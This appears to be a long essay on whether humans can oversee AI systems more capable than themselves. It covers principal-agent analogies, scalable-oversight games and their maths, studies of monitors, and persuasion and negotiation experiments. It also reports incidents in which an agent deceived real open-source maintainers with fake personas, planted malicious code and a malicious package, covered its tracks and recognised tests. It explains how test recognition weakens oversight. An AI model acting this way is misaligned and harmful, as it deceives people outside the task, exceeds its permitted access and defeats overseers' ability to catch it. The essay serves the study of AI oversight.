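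Economists and political scientists study these relationships as principal–agent problems. A principal, such as a shareholder or voter, relies on an agent, such as a manager or minister, who knows more about the work and may want something different. The principal usually can't watch everything the agent does. An official can use the peas trick on a busy minister by presenting two bad options alongside the one the official prefers.

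One remedy is to give both sides the same interests, for example by paying managers partly in shares. Another is to make cheating unprofitable on average. Suppose a manager can steal $10,000, and an audit would expose the theft one time in ten. Theft then loses money on average if fines and lost earnings leave an exposed manager more than $90,000 worse off. The owner doesn't have to understand the accounts or guess when the manager will steal. But if a cleverer manager cuts the chance of exposure to one in 100, the loss has to exceed $990,000. With an AI system, the owner also has to find something the agent would mind losing.

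Rivals help because they have the skill to find misconduct and a reason to publicise it. Most voters can't analyse a budget, but the opposition party employs people who can. Auditors check a company's accounts for shareholders, but they may not report problems if they have a conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and approved misleading accounts for years. Some of the first people to question the accounts were investors who would profit if Enron's share price fell.

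Slaveholders are a much worse model for oversight, though they often held power over people more intelligent than themselves. They kept that power mainly through violence, backed by laws and patrols, so their success is little evidence that people can outwit someone smarter. Much of the American South also made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Frederick Douglass still learned, partly by giving bread to white boys in return for lessons, and escaped in 1838. Slaveholders failed to keep many people ignorant or captive, but slavery survived because those who escaped couldn't bring down the whole system, whereas an overseer of a superintelligence might not survive a single escape.

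These cases show that people can direct others more able than themselves for a long time. They don't refute Hinton, who was talking about much larger gaps. In the successful cases, someone about as able as the agent does the checking. Physicists advised on Oppenheimer, accountants check other accountants, and the courts that protect a rich orphan are run by adults. For a superintelligence, the equivalent would be another superintelligence. Hinton reaches the same conclusion by analogy with the family, telling Zhao that only other AI mothers could control one that went rogue.

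In Cotra's account, optimists think developers could reward one model for reporting another's misbehaviour, so that even a sycophant would expose schemers. Pessimists expect most models to be schemers, which don't care about approval and would gain more by cooperating against people once they were strong enough. Human rivals collude too, but an honest outsider can often understand what they did once somebody reveals it.

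### Authority over something nobody understands

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Rost asks whether institutions can survive a very large gap in intelligence. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited public job, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions can override it and must periodically renew its authority. He assumes that it at least tries to do its job, so the difficulties he finds don't depend on a hostile machine.

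He starts with arrangements that work. Legislators let central bankers set interest rates because the bankers know more and are under less pressure to please voters. In return, central banks publish minutes, and politicians can question the banks' heads in the legislature and replace them. One check can make up for weakness in another. If the minutes are vague, a well-briefed legislator can still ask why inflation is above target.

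The Roman dictator had more power and stricter limits. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint one for up to six months. Cincinnatus took the job in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that the limits held because dictators were only somewhat more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected them to step down, and faced consequences if they didn't. Emergency powers have tended to last longer when those conditions weakened.

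Rost expects the checks to fail together if the intelligence gap is very large, because they all rely on people understanding what the agent is doing. The minutes would be incomprehensible, the legislators couldn't judge the answers, and nobody would know when a replacement was needed. Adding more checks gives little extra protection if they all depend on the same committee's understanding.

This is a useful warning against counting safeguards without asking what they have in common, but it doesn't establish how large a gap is too large. Rost calls a gap "radical" when it leaves people unable to evaluate the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail there partly by definition. He addresses a different charge of circularity, that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn rule by a superintelligence. His reply that the same standards give mixed results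 for existing institutions is fair, but it doesn't locate the threshold either.

Some checks require less understanding. People don't need to know how a central bank makes decisions to notice that prices have doubled. Rost accepts that judging by results is the most promising approach and suggests limiting a superintelligence to work whose results people can assess. He worries that it would understand the measures better than its overseers and could improve the numbers without improving anything else. It might also change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it.

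Giving an AI system a fixed term, like the Roman dictator's, would work like a monthly stop at Wiener's bottle factory, provided the system can't prevent the term from ending. But somebody would still have to decide whether to renew the system's authority, and it would be hard to refuse if the system had performed well.

Rost describes how such decisions could add up to the gradual handover of control that Katja Grace wrote about. A legislature sees the system do one job well and gives it another. In an emergency the system exceeds its authority with good results, and the legislature approves the action afterwards. Each decision can be reasonable and democratic, yet people may end up unable to take the authority back.

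Rost considers only one superintelligence and says that several, with different goals, might check each other. That would be closer to how auditors and opposition parties protect people now. A company's owner can usually find an accountant with no connection to the manager. Independent AI auditors would be harder to find if all those available came from the same few developers and learned from much the same data.

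## 2025 and 2026: measuring how oversight weakens as the gap grows

Rost could not say how large a gap in intelligence defeats oversight, and nobody can yet test people against a superintelligence. But researchers can have a weak AI model oversee a stronger one and measure how the results change as the gap grows. In an early attempt, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. Many of the answers were wrong, but GPT-4 still became more accurate than its teacher. On language tasks, it typically closed about half the distance between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct answers. Encouraging it to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, though, larger student models closed a smaller share of the distance.

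Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI improve on these methods. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between two small models in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% of it in five days. The copies' best method made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable model. Some of the copies also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the student to give that answer and ignore its teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified the cheats.

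The student in this kind of experiment has no reason to fool its teacher. Burns and colleagues also warn that their results may be too optimistic, because GPT-4 had been trained on a lot of writing by people who knew the right answers. A superhuman model's knowledge might be harder to draw out. To find out how well a weak overseer copes with an agent trying to get past it, researchers have to make the two compete.

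### Two ratings for every model

Engels and colleagues did this in early 2025 with games between an overseer and an opponent. Every model played both roles against every other model. From the results, the researchers gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. The difference between an overseer's rating and an opponent's gives the overseer's chance of winning. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one.

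They expected skill at any game to depend on general ability in three stages. If g is a model's general rating, its skill is

- s₁, when g is below some level g₁
- s₁ + α(g − g₁), when g is between g₁ and g₂
- s₂, when g is above g₂

A toddler is below g₁ at chess, so becoming a little cleverer won't help the toddler win. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, more general ability adds no skill, as with an adult who already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly.

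The upper level matters most for the dispute about superintelligence. If opponents at some point stop performing better as they get smarter, an overseer who can match an opponent at that level can match any smarter one. If they keep improving, or level off only far above what the overseer can match, the overseer's chances keep falling as the gap widens.

Engels and colleagues first checked the curve on Counting-to-21, which has a known winning strategy. They asked language models to write short programs that play the game, then had the programs play each other. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the strategy. At the top, programs that moved first had higher ratings than those that moved second, as expected when the first player can force a win. The weaker models fitted the curve less well, and the researchers suspect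 this is because Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect what people like in a chatbot, not just how intelligent it is.

### Four oversight games

In Mafia, a party game, the overseers are five villagers who try to identify a secret killer among them by talking and voting. In debate, the overseer is the judge and the two debaters are the opponents. In the third game, the opponent hides a flaw in a computer program that still passes its usual tests, and the overseer has to say whether the program is sound.

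The fourth game is a simulated escape. One model plays an AI system at a fictional company and tries to gain people's trust and escape, while the overseer plays the monitor that has to stop it. Each submits five actions for every month of the story. A third model narrates what happens and decides after five months whether the AI has escaped.

For each game, the table shows how skill changed with general ability, and the success rate Engels and colleagues predict for oversight if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

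| Game | Overseer's skill | Opponent's skill | Predicted success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Hidden code flaws | Rises slowly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The result for debate is much weaker than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. As the gap grows, the predicted success rate for debate levels off at about 50%, roughly what guessing would achieve. In a summary of an earlier version of the work, Engels and colleagues described success as falling quickly towards zero once the gap passed about 1,000 points.

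In three of the four games, the overseer would gain if both sides became more intelligent by the same amount. The exception is hidden code flaws, which is also the most worrying case because AI already writes a lot of the world's software. But the simulated escape, one of the three, has the lowest predicted success for the overseer, presumably because opponents start so far ahead. An overseer therefore needs a starting advantage as well as a game in which intelligence helps it more than its opponent.

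In the code game, more capable opponents produced more flaws that worked, but encouragingly, these were no harder to detect than working flaws from weaker models. However, the flaws were simple enough that people could often have spotted them, whereas real attacks can be spread over many files.

### Overseeing in stages

A weak overseer may do better working through intermediate models than checking the strongest model directly. It could check a model slightly more capable than itself, then let that model check the next one, and so on up to the strongest. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Many plans for controlling superintelligence rely on something like it, with people as the first overseers.

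Every check has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of skill to both overseers and opponents, and that neither levels off. Let G be the general gap between the first overseer and the final opponent. Let D be the domain gap, which is how much better the final opponent is at this particular game than the first overseer. If there are n equal steps, the overseer at each step is ahead by

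lead = G − D − G/n

and the chance that every check succeeds is

p = (1 + 10^(−lead/400))^(−n)

If the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0, the final opponent is much more capable in general but only as good at this game as the first overseer.

| Steps | Overseer's lead | Chance at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
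| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 360 | 89% | 31% |

With two steps, the first overseer checks a model only 200 points above it. The overseer is 200 points better at the game than that model, so the check succeeds 76% of the time. The middle model then oversees the final opponent with the same 200-point advantage at the game, so the second check also succeeds 76% of the time. The chance that both checks succeed is 58%.

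Each extra step makes every check easier but adds another check that can fail. Going from one step to two helps because each check becomes much easier. Beyond two steps, the checks don't get easier by enough to make up for the added one. The lead can't exceed 400 points with any number of steps, so no check can be more than 91% likely to succeed.

Staging helps here only because the game favours overseers, who are 400 points better at it than opponents of the same general ability. Without that advantage, the domain gap would also be 400, and the overseer would be weaker than its opponent at every step. It would then succeed 9% of the time with one step, 6% with two and 2% with four. So dividing a large gap into small ones doesn't help an overseer who would lose to an opponent of its own ability.

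The predictions for the four games already assume the best number of steps. In debate, Mafia and the simulated escape, that number rises as the gap widens. In the game with hidden code flaws, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but beyond that a single step is better because the opponents' skill has overtaken the overseers'.

The formula treats each check as a separate contest. In practice, one failure could make others more likely, for example if all the models share a blind spot because they learned from similar data. A failed check may also go unnoticed, since the untrustworthy model that gets through becomes the next overseer. Winning a game of Mafia against a model doesn't make that model trustworthy enough to check another, so a real chain would need some way to turn a successful check into a model that reliably does its job.

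Oversight also has to keep working round after round. If each round carried a 10% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would fall below half after seven rounds. Engels and colleagues contrast their success rates with American safety standards for nuclear reactors, which require the chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year.

### A gap that nobody tested

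The general ratings of the models in these games ran from 1,103 for a small version of Meta's Llama to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. The predictions for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond this range, on the assumption that they stay straight.

That is a big assumption for hidden code flaws. Even the strongest opponents got little more than half of their attempts past the weakest overseers, and those pairs had the widest gaps in the experiment. The predicted 10% success rate for overseers could be right, but it is far below any rate the researchers observed. The actual rate could also be higher or lower if performance levelled off, depending on which side reached its limit first.

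Chatbot ratings are also a doubtful measure of intelligence because they depend on which answers voters prefer. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of eleven. Once two models are better than the voters at a subject, the voters may be unable to tell which is more capable. The ratings could then show a small gap even if the real one is enormous.

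The games are also artificial. The researchers told the opponents to deceive, and a model that can describe an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. In 12% of the escape stories, the narrator made the person the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot site. One model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually refused to play. All of the models are now well behind the best ones, so the numbers are weak evidence of how today's models would do.

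Weak models may also be poor substitutes for people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debates between copies of a strong model improved people's accuracy but didn't consistently help weaker AI judges. An experiment with only AI overseers could therefore underestimate how well a method would work with human overseers, or overestimate it if people were easier to fool.

### Judges that leave the logic to a program

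Later studies have tried more practical kinds of oversight. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested how well AI monitors could tell, from a model's written reasoning, when it had exploited a loophole in a maths test instead of solving the problem. Larger monitors did better, though going from 14 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) helped only a little. More capable models were harder to catch cheating because they wrote more convincing reasoning.

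Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, found a similar decline and a way to avoid much of it. They collected records of AI agents at work, including some in which an agent had invented results instead of admitting failure. The agents and judges ranged from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Ordinary AI judges correctly assessed 78–85% of the records from the smallest agents but only 62–71% of those from the largest. With the researchers' method, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and even the smallest judge was right about the largest agents more than 90% of the time.

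The method gives the judge much less to decide. Suppose somebody asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel that starts on 15 March. An ordinary judge reads the whole record to form an opinion and may overlook the dates. In this method, a language model turns the request into precise rules and picks out the relevant facts, and a conventional program checks the facts against the rules. The program finds that the $750 total is within budget but the hotel starts a day early, so the booking fails.

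A persuasive agent gains little from arguing that the booking is fine, because the program checks only what the agent did and what happened. A verifier in an interactive proof has the same advantage, since the claim is precise enough for a weak party to check. But here a language model still has to translate the request, and it can leave out a rule or misread a fact. If the customer also wanted a quiet hotel, someone would have to define "quiet" before the program could check for it.

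The method was less accurate on two other sets of tests, scoring between 64% and 84% depending on the agent, though it still beat ordinary judges. The researchers had no independent record of which answers were right, so they used a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A deception that fooled all three would have counted as honest work. The results therefore show that a small model can usually match the verdict of much stronger ones, which is useful only as long as people have stronger models they can trust.

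An agent can also learn from the checks. When Claude Opus 4.5 was told exactly which rules it had broken and tried again, its safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds. This is a good result if the rules cover everything that matters, but Zhou and colleagues warn that somebody could use the same knowledge of the rules to design agents that satisfy every one of them while pursuing a hidden goal.

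Overseers can also fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gave nine AI monitors a task in which a leak of information eventually showed up as a simple mismatch between types of data. A 20-line program could detect it perfectly, but the monitors averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. More capable monitors did no better, although nine is too few to rule out a modest effect. Most of the shortfall disappeared when the researchers told the monitors what to compare, leaving about 16 points unexplained. An overseer may gain more from knowing what to look for than from being smarter.

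A monitor can be somewhat useful even when it is less capable than the agent it watches. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a second, unwanted task alongside their ordinary work. Agents completed the unwanted task 46.0% of the time when they expected a monitor to question them but it didn't, and 20.7% of the time when it did. Questioning also helped when the monitor scored below the agent on general ability.

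### Bargaining with a more capable model

An overseer that receives a correct warning still has to act on it. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had AI models negotiate over a used car. The asking price was $12,600, but the seller knew that the transmission was failing and might cost about $6,000 to replace within six months. The researchers told the seller to hide this. In some trials, a small monitor read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when it detected deception.

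The warnings helped a buyer with 27 billion parameters facing a seller with 235 billion. It walked away from about 8% of negotiations without warnings and 41% with them. But a buyer with only 2 billion parameters still accepted a deal with the same seller more than half the time. It had been warned that the seller was hiding something but couldn't use this to make a better offer or refuse the deal. A fixed rule to walk away after any warning would have protected it without any bargaining skill, but the buyer would have missed some good deals when the warning was false.

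The seller still deceived the buyer after being told about the monitor. The monitor detected about as many deceptions as before, though the buyer walked away more often, in 56% of negotiations.

The monitor flagged the smallest seller for deception most often, but much of the difference came from false alarms. In 100 negotiations with the smallest buyer, it flagged the smallest seller 179 times, compared with 108 for the seller with 235 billion parameters. When Coffey and colleagues checked a sample of the warnings, 35% of those about the smallest seller were wrong, compared with 10% for the larger one. Correcting for this leaves about 116 real deceptions by the smallest seller and 97 by the larger one. The larger seller may also have hidden more of its deceptions, but the researchers didn't count those the monitor missed. They also ran no significance tests, so small differences may be due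 to chance.

A more capable model can win at bargaining without being told to deceive anyone. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in simulated supply-chain negotiations, GPT-5.2 earned $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when the roles were reversed.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents of unequal ability bargain over real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell for them without a human approving each deal. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, it secretly gave some people Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and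 $38 when Haiku did.

The employees didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. In the two mixed markets, 28 people were represented by Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Anthropic showed them what they had bought and sold in each market without naming the model, and 11 of the 28 preferred Haiku's results.

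## 2025 and 2026: who fools whom between people and AI models

The people whom Claude Haiku represented in Project Deal got worse prices without noticing, though nobody had set out to fool them. Models can also change people's minds on purpose. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute online debates against either each other or OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers assigned the sides and the topics, such as school uniforms. Some debaters also received basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political party. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds of its opponent ending up closer to its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without them, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than people. The facts did not measurably help human debaters.

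Shifting someone's opinion of school uniforms is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing the harder task in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Quiz takers earned a bonus for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards an answer the researchers had chosen. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who also earned a bonus for succeeding. When the chosen answer was wrong, quiz takers picked it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human persuader. When it was right, the figures were 89% and 85%. Claude's lead was therefore larger when it was misleading people, although its overall lead narrowed as the quiz went on.

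These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will be no better than trained humans at this kind of persuasion. But the human persuaders had no special training, and a quiz taker who believed a false answer lost only a small bonus.

Persuasiveness doesn't seem to depend mainly on general ability. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Models trained with ten times as much computing power moved people's opinions only about 1.6 percentage points more. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make models less accurate. Similarly, practice against imitations of people mattered more to Leela's success at odds chess than playing strength did.

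### The maintainer who refused

Quiz takers have little reason to be suspicious, whereas part of the software maintainer's job in Christiano's story was to reject bad code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the case in its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see what the models could do at their best.

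*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 couldn't find the data by the intended route. The agent noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, and looked for a project that the machine might be downloading software from. It chose a project run by people with no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code, researched the maintainers and invented several people to press one of them into accepting the code. It told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". After somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity.

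The maintainer still refused the code. A member of the public was also suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment built for the purpose. According to Field, the agent also hacked the maintainer's email, but AISI's list of the four most significant behaviours doesn't include that.

UK AISI found out on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and the attempt on the project had lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

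Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, AISI's instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, which may have pushed the agent towards other routes, but it behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. This is a small example of copies of a model acting as a group, which Patel's reader feared.

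The maintainer was in a strong position because the agent needed his or her consent, and he or she lost nothing by refusing. The same model, Mythos 5, succeeded in another incident where it needed nobody's approval. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it automatically. The model then used a password or similar credential leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Anthropic described this in September 2026, along with three other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises.

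### The shopkeeper that gave everything away

People still fool models too. In late 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where it chose the stock, set prices and took requests over the office chat. Joanna Stern described the result that December in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars*. One reporter used more than 140 messages to convince the model that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then started giving its goods away. Others talked it into buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

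Anthropic then switched to a newer model and added a second AI agent as chief executive, to keep the shopkeeper from giving discounts. This worked for a while, but the journalists then forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers, and both agents eventually accepted them.

The shopkeeper was in much the same position as Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, but with worse odds. Dozens of people could try to persuade it as often as they liked, and they lost nothing by failing. It also had no way to check whether the minutes were real. A more capable model might have asked somebody at Anthropic to confirm them, as a sensible human shopkeeper would. But greater intelligence won't expose a forgery if it contains no mistake and there is nobody to ask.

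In 2026 people were still looking for ways past the safeguards on far better models, and companies were paying them to do it. Anthropic offers rewards for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to help with something its safeguards should block. In February it set a goal of building an automated method that could find at least as much as its hundreds of bounty hunters combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal in October, after comparing its system with bounties run against its biological-weapons filters between April and September. Automated systems may therefore already be better than people at getting past the filters on AI models. A person can then use the tricks a computer finds, as happened with KataGo.

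It is harder to tell whether people find better models more difficult to fool. Anthropic's newer shopkeeper held out longer than the old one, but the journalists had more practice by then, and running a vending machine in a newsroom isn't a controlled experiment. Better evidence comes from researchers who try to fool models with fake test environments.

### What an overseer can do to a model

The maintainer didn't know the agent and saw only what it posted. AISI had the whole record, including the agent's written reasoning, and could rerun the model from any point in it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the people it was attacking were real. It had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

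Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the replies from websites, so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked copies of the model about the situation.

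After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. So the model could give the right answer when asked, but that answer seldom affected what it did.

Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also often went ahead in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. This finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

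An overseer can put an AI model through the same hour 25 times, with a different memory each time, which no interrogator can do to a human suspect. An overseer can also use copies that have no stake in the task. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the PyPI incident, the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. In other experiments, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

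Overseers can have these advantages and still be fooled. In July 2026, Anthropic said its incidents happened because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Their instructions had told them so, and had also said they had no internet access, but someone had set up the environment wrongly, so they did. By September, about six weeks later, the company had changed its mind. It now thinks Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real and interpreted it in whatever way let the task continue. It regrets relying on what the model wrote about its own beliefs, though the model may have been fooling itself as much as anyone else.

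### Tests that the model can recognise

The advantage overseers rely on most is their ability to stage tests, which is also the usual answer to Bostrom's treacherous turn. The better a model can tell a test from real work, the less protection testing provides.

Suppose a model has many opportunities to misbehave, and 10% of them are tests that always catch misbehaviour. If the model can't recognise a test, each misdeed has a 10% chance of being caught, so the chance that it gets caught at least once in 20 misdeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Now suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves in those. Out of 100 opportunities, it passes up nine and misbehaves in the other 91, only one of which is a test. The chance that it gets caught at least once in 20 misdeeds falls to 1 − (90/91)²⁰, or about 20%.

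| Tests the model recognises | Chance that one misdeed is in a test | Chance of catching it within 20 misdeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 88% |
| Half | 5.3% | 66% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 20% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 2% |

The overseer can make up for this with more tests, but it would need many of them. If the model recognises 90% of tests, about 53% of all opportunities would have to be tests to bring the chance of catching it back to 88%.

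The overseer loses its advantage only if the model can tell tests from real opportunities. A model that is merely suspicious is less of a problem. If the model also mistook 90% of real opportunities for tests, it would behave in those too. It would then misbehave in only 10 of the 100 opportunities. One of those 10 would be a test, so each misdeed would again carry a 10% risk of being caught.

In 2025 models could already tell fairly well when they were being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of test transcripts and real ones. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the researchers' human baseline. That September, Anthropic published test results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a system card, the document developers use to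 report such results for a new model. In an automated audit, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts.

Järviniemi and colleagues left the newer GPT-6 Astra out of their reruns of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the later model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This is the best evidence so far that people are losing their ability to fool models, at least with fakes as elaborate as a simulated internet.

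Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of the reruns, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this large apparent improvement on Mythos 5 may be partly because Opus 5.5 more often suspected a test of its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether newer models have improved or just noticed the evaluation. Both could be true of the same model. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the model in an environment it believes is real.

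Whether suspecting a test makes a model behave better depends on what kind of test it suspects. A model has a reason to be careful if it thinks its overseers are checking its character, but it may decide that nobody can get hurt if it thinks it is in a simulated hacking exercise. Mythos 5 leaned towards believing it was in a simulation, on poor evidence. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

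Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own replicas. When it gave models a hacking task that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In a replica of the PyPI incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly describing the environment as simulated, so they might have behaved well on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also described its environment as simulated when it wasn't, so AISI recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence against a model even if the model makes this claim.

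### Reading what the model doesn't write

An overseer could get around much of this by finding out directly whether a model thinks it is in a test. Developers can record every number inside a neural network as it works, which nobody can do with a human brain. Interpreting those numbers is hard, but researchers have had some success at identifying the concepts a model is using before it writes anything. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may represent "Texas" internally before answering "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool of this kind that finds such intermediate steps more reliably than earlier versions did.

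Developers can also change a model's internal activity. While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. This suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. Overseers who can do this don't need a perfectly realistic test, because they can make the model less able to notice the flaws in an ordinary one. But they have to find the right patterns, and suppressing them may change the model in other ways.

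The need for such tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a complete account of how a neural network works. In December 2026 the team announced that it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

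Some of these tools translate internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them while its models are working for customers. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The PyPI investigation shows why. Internal evidence suggested that Mythos 5 had overstated its confidence that nothing was real, but Anthropic called this evidence weak, even though its researchers had a complete record and weeks to study it. A monitor watching a live model has to detect a problem soon enough to stop the model.

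### Finding out in time

An overseer who keeps complete records can eventually find most kinds of misbehaviour, but may take a long time to look. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins like the ones it had found, but missed some transcripts in which a model had been able to reach the internet. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, but one of the four had gone unnoticed from January until August. AISI has also gone back over about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

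People relied on an AI model to search those transcripts because reading the 9.2 million flagged ones, at one minute each, would take a person about 75 years of full-time work. So Anthropic's oversight of Claude depends partly on Claude, which again raises the question of whether the overseer's assistant is honest. In this case an honest assistant had little deception to detect, because the models in the four incidents had not tried to hide what they did.

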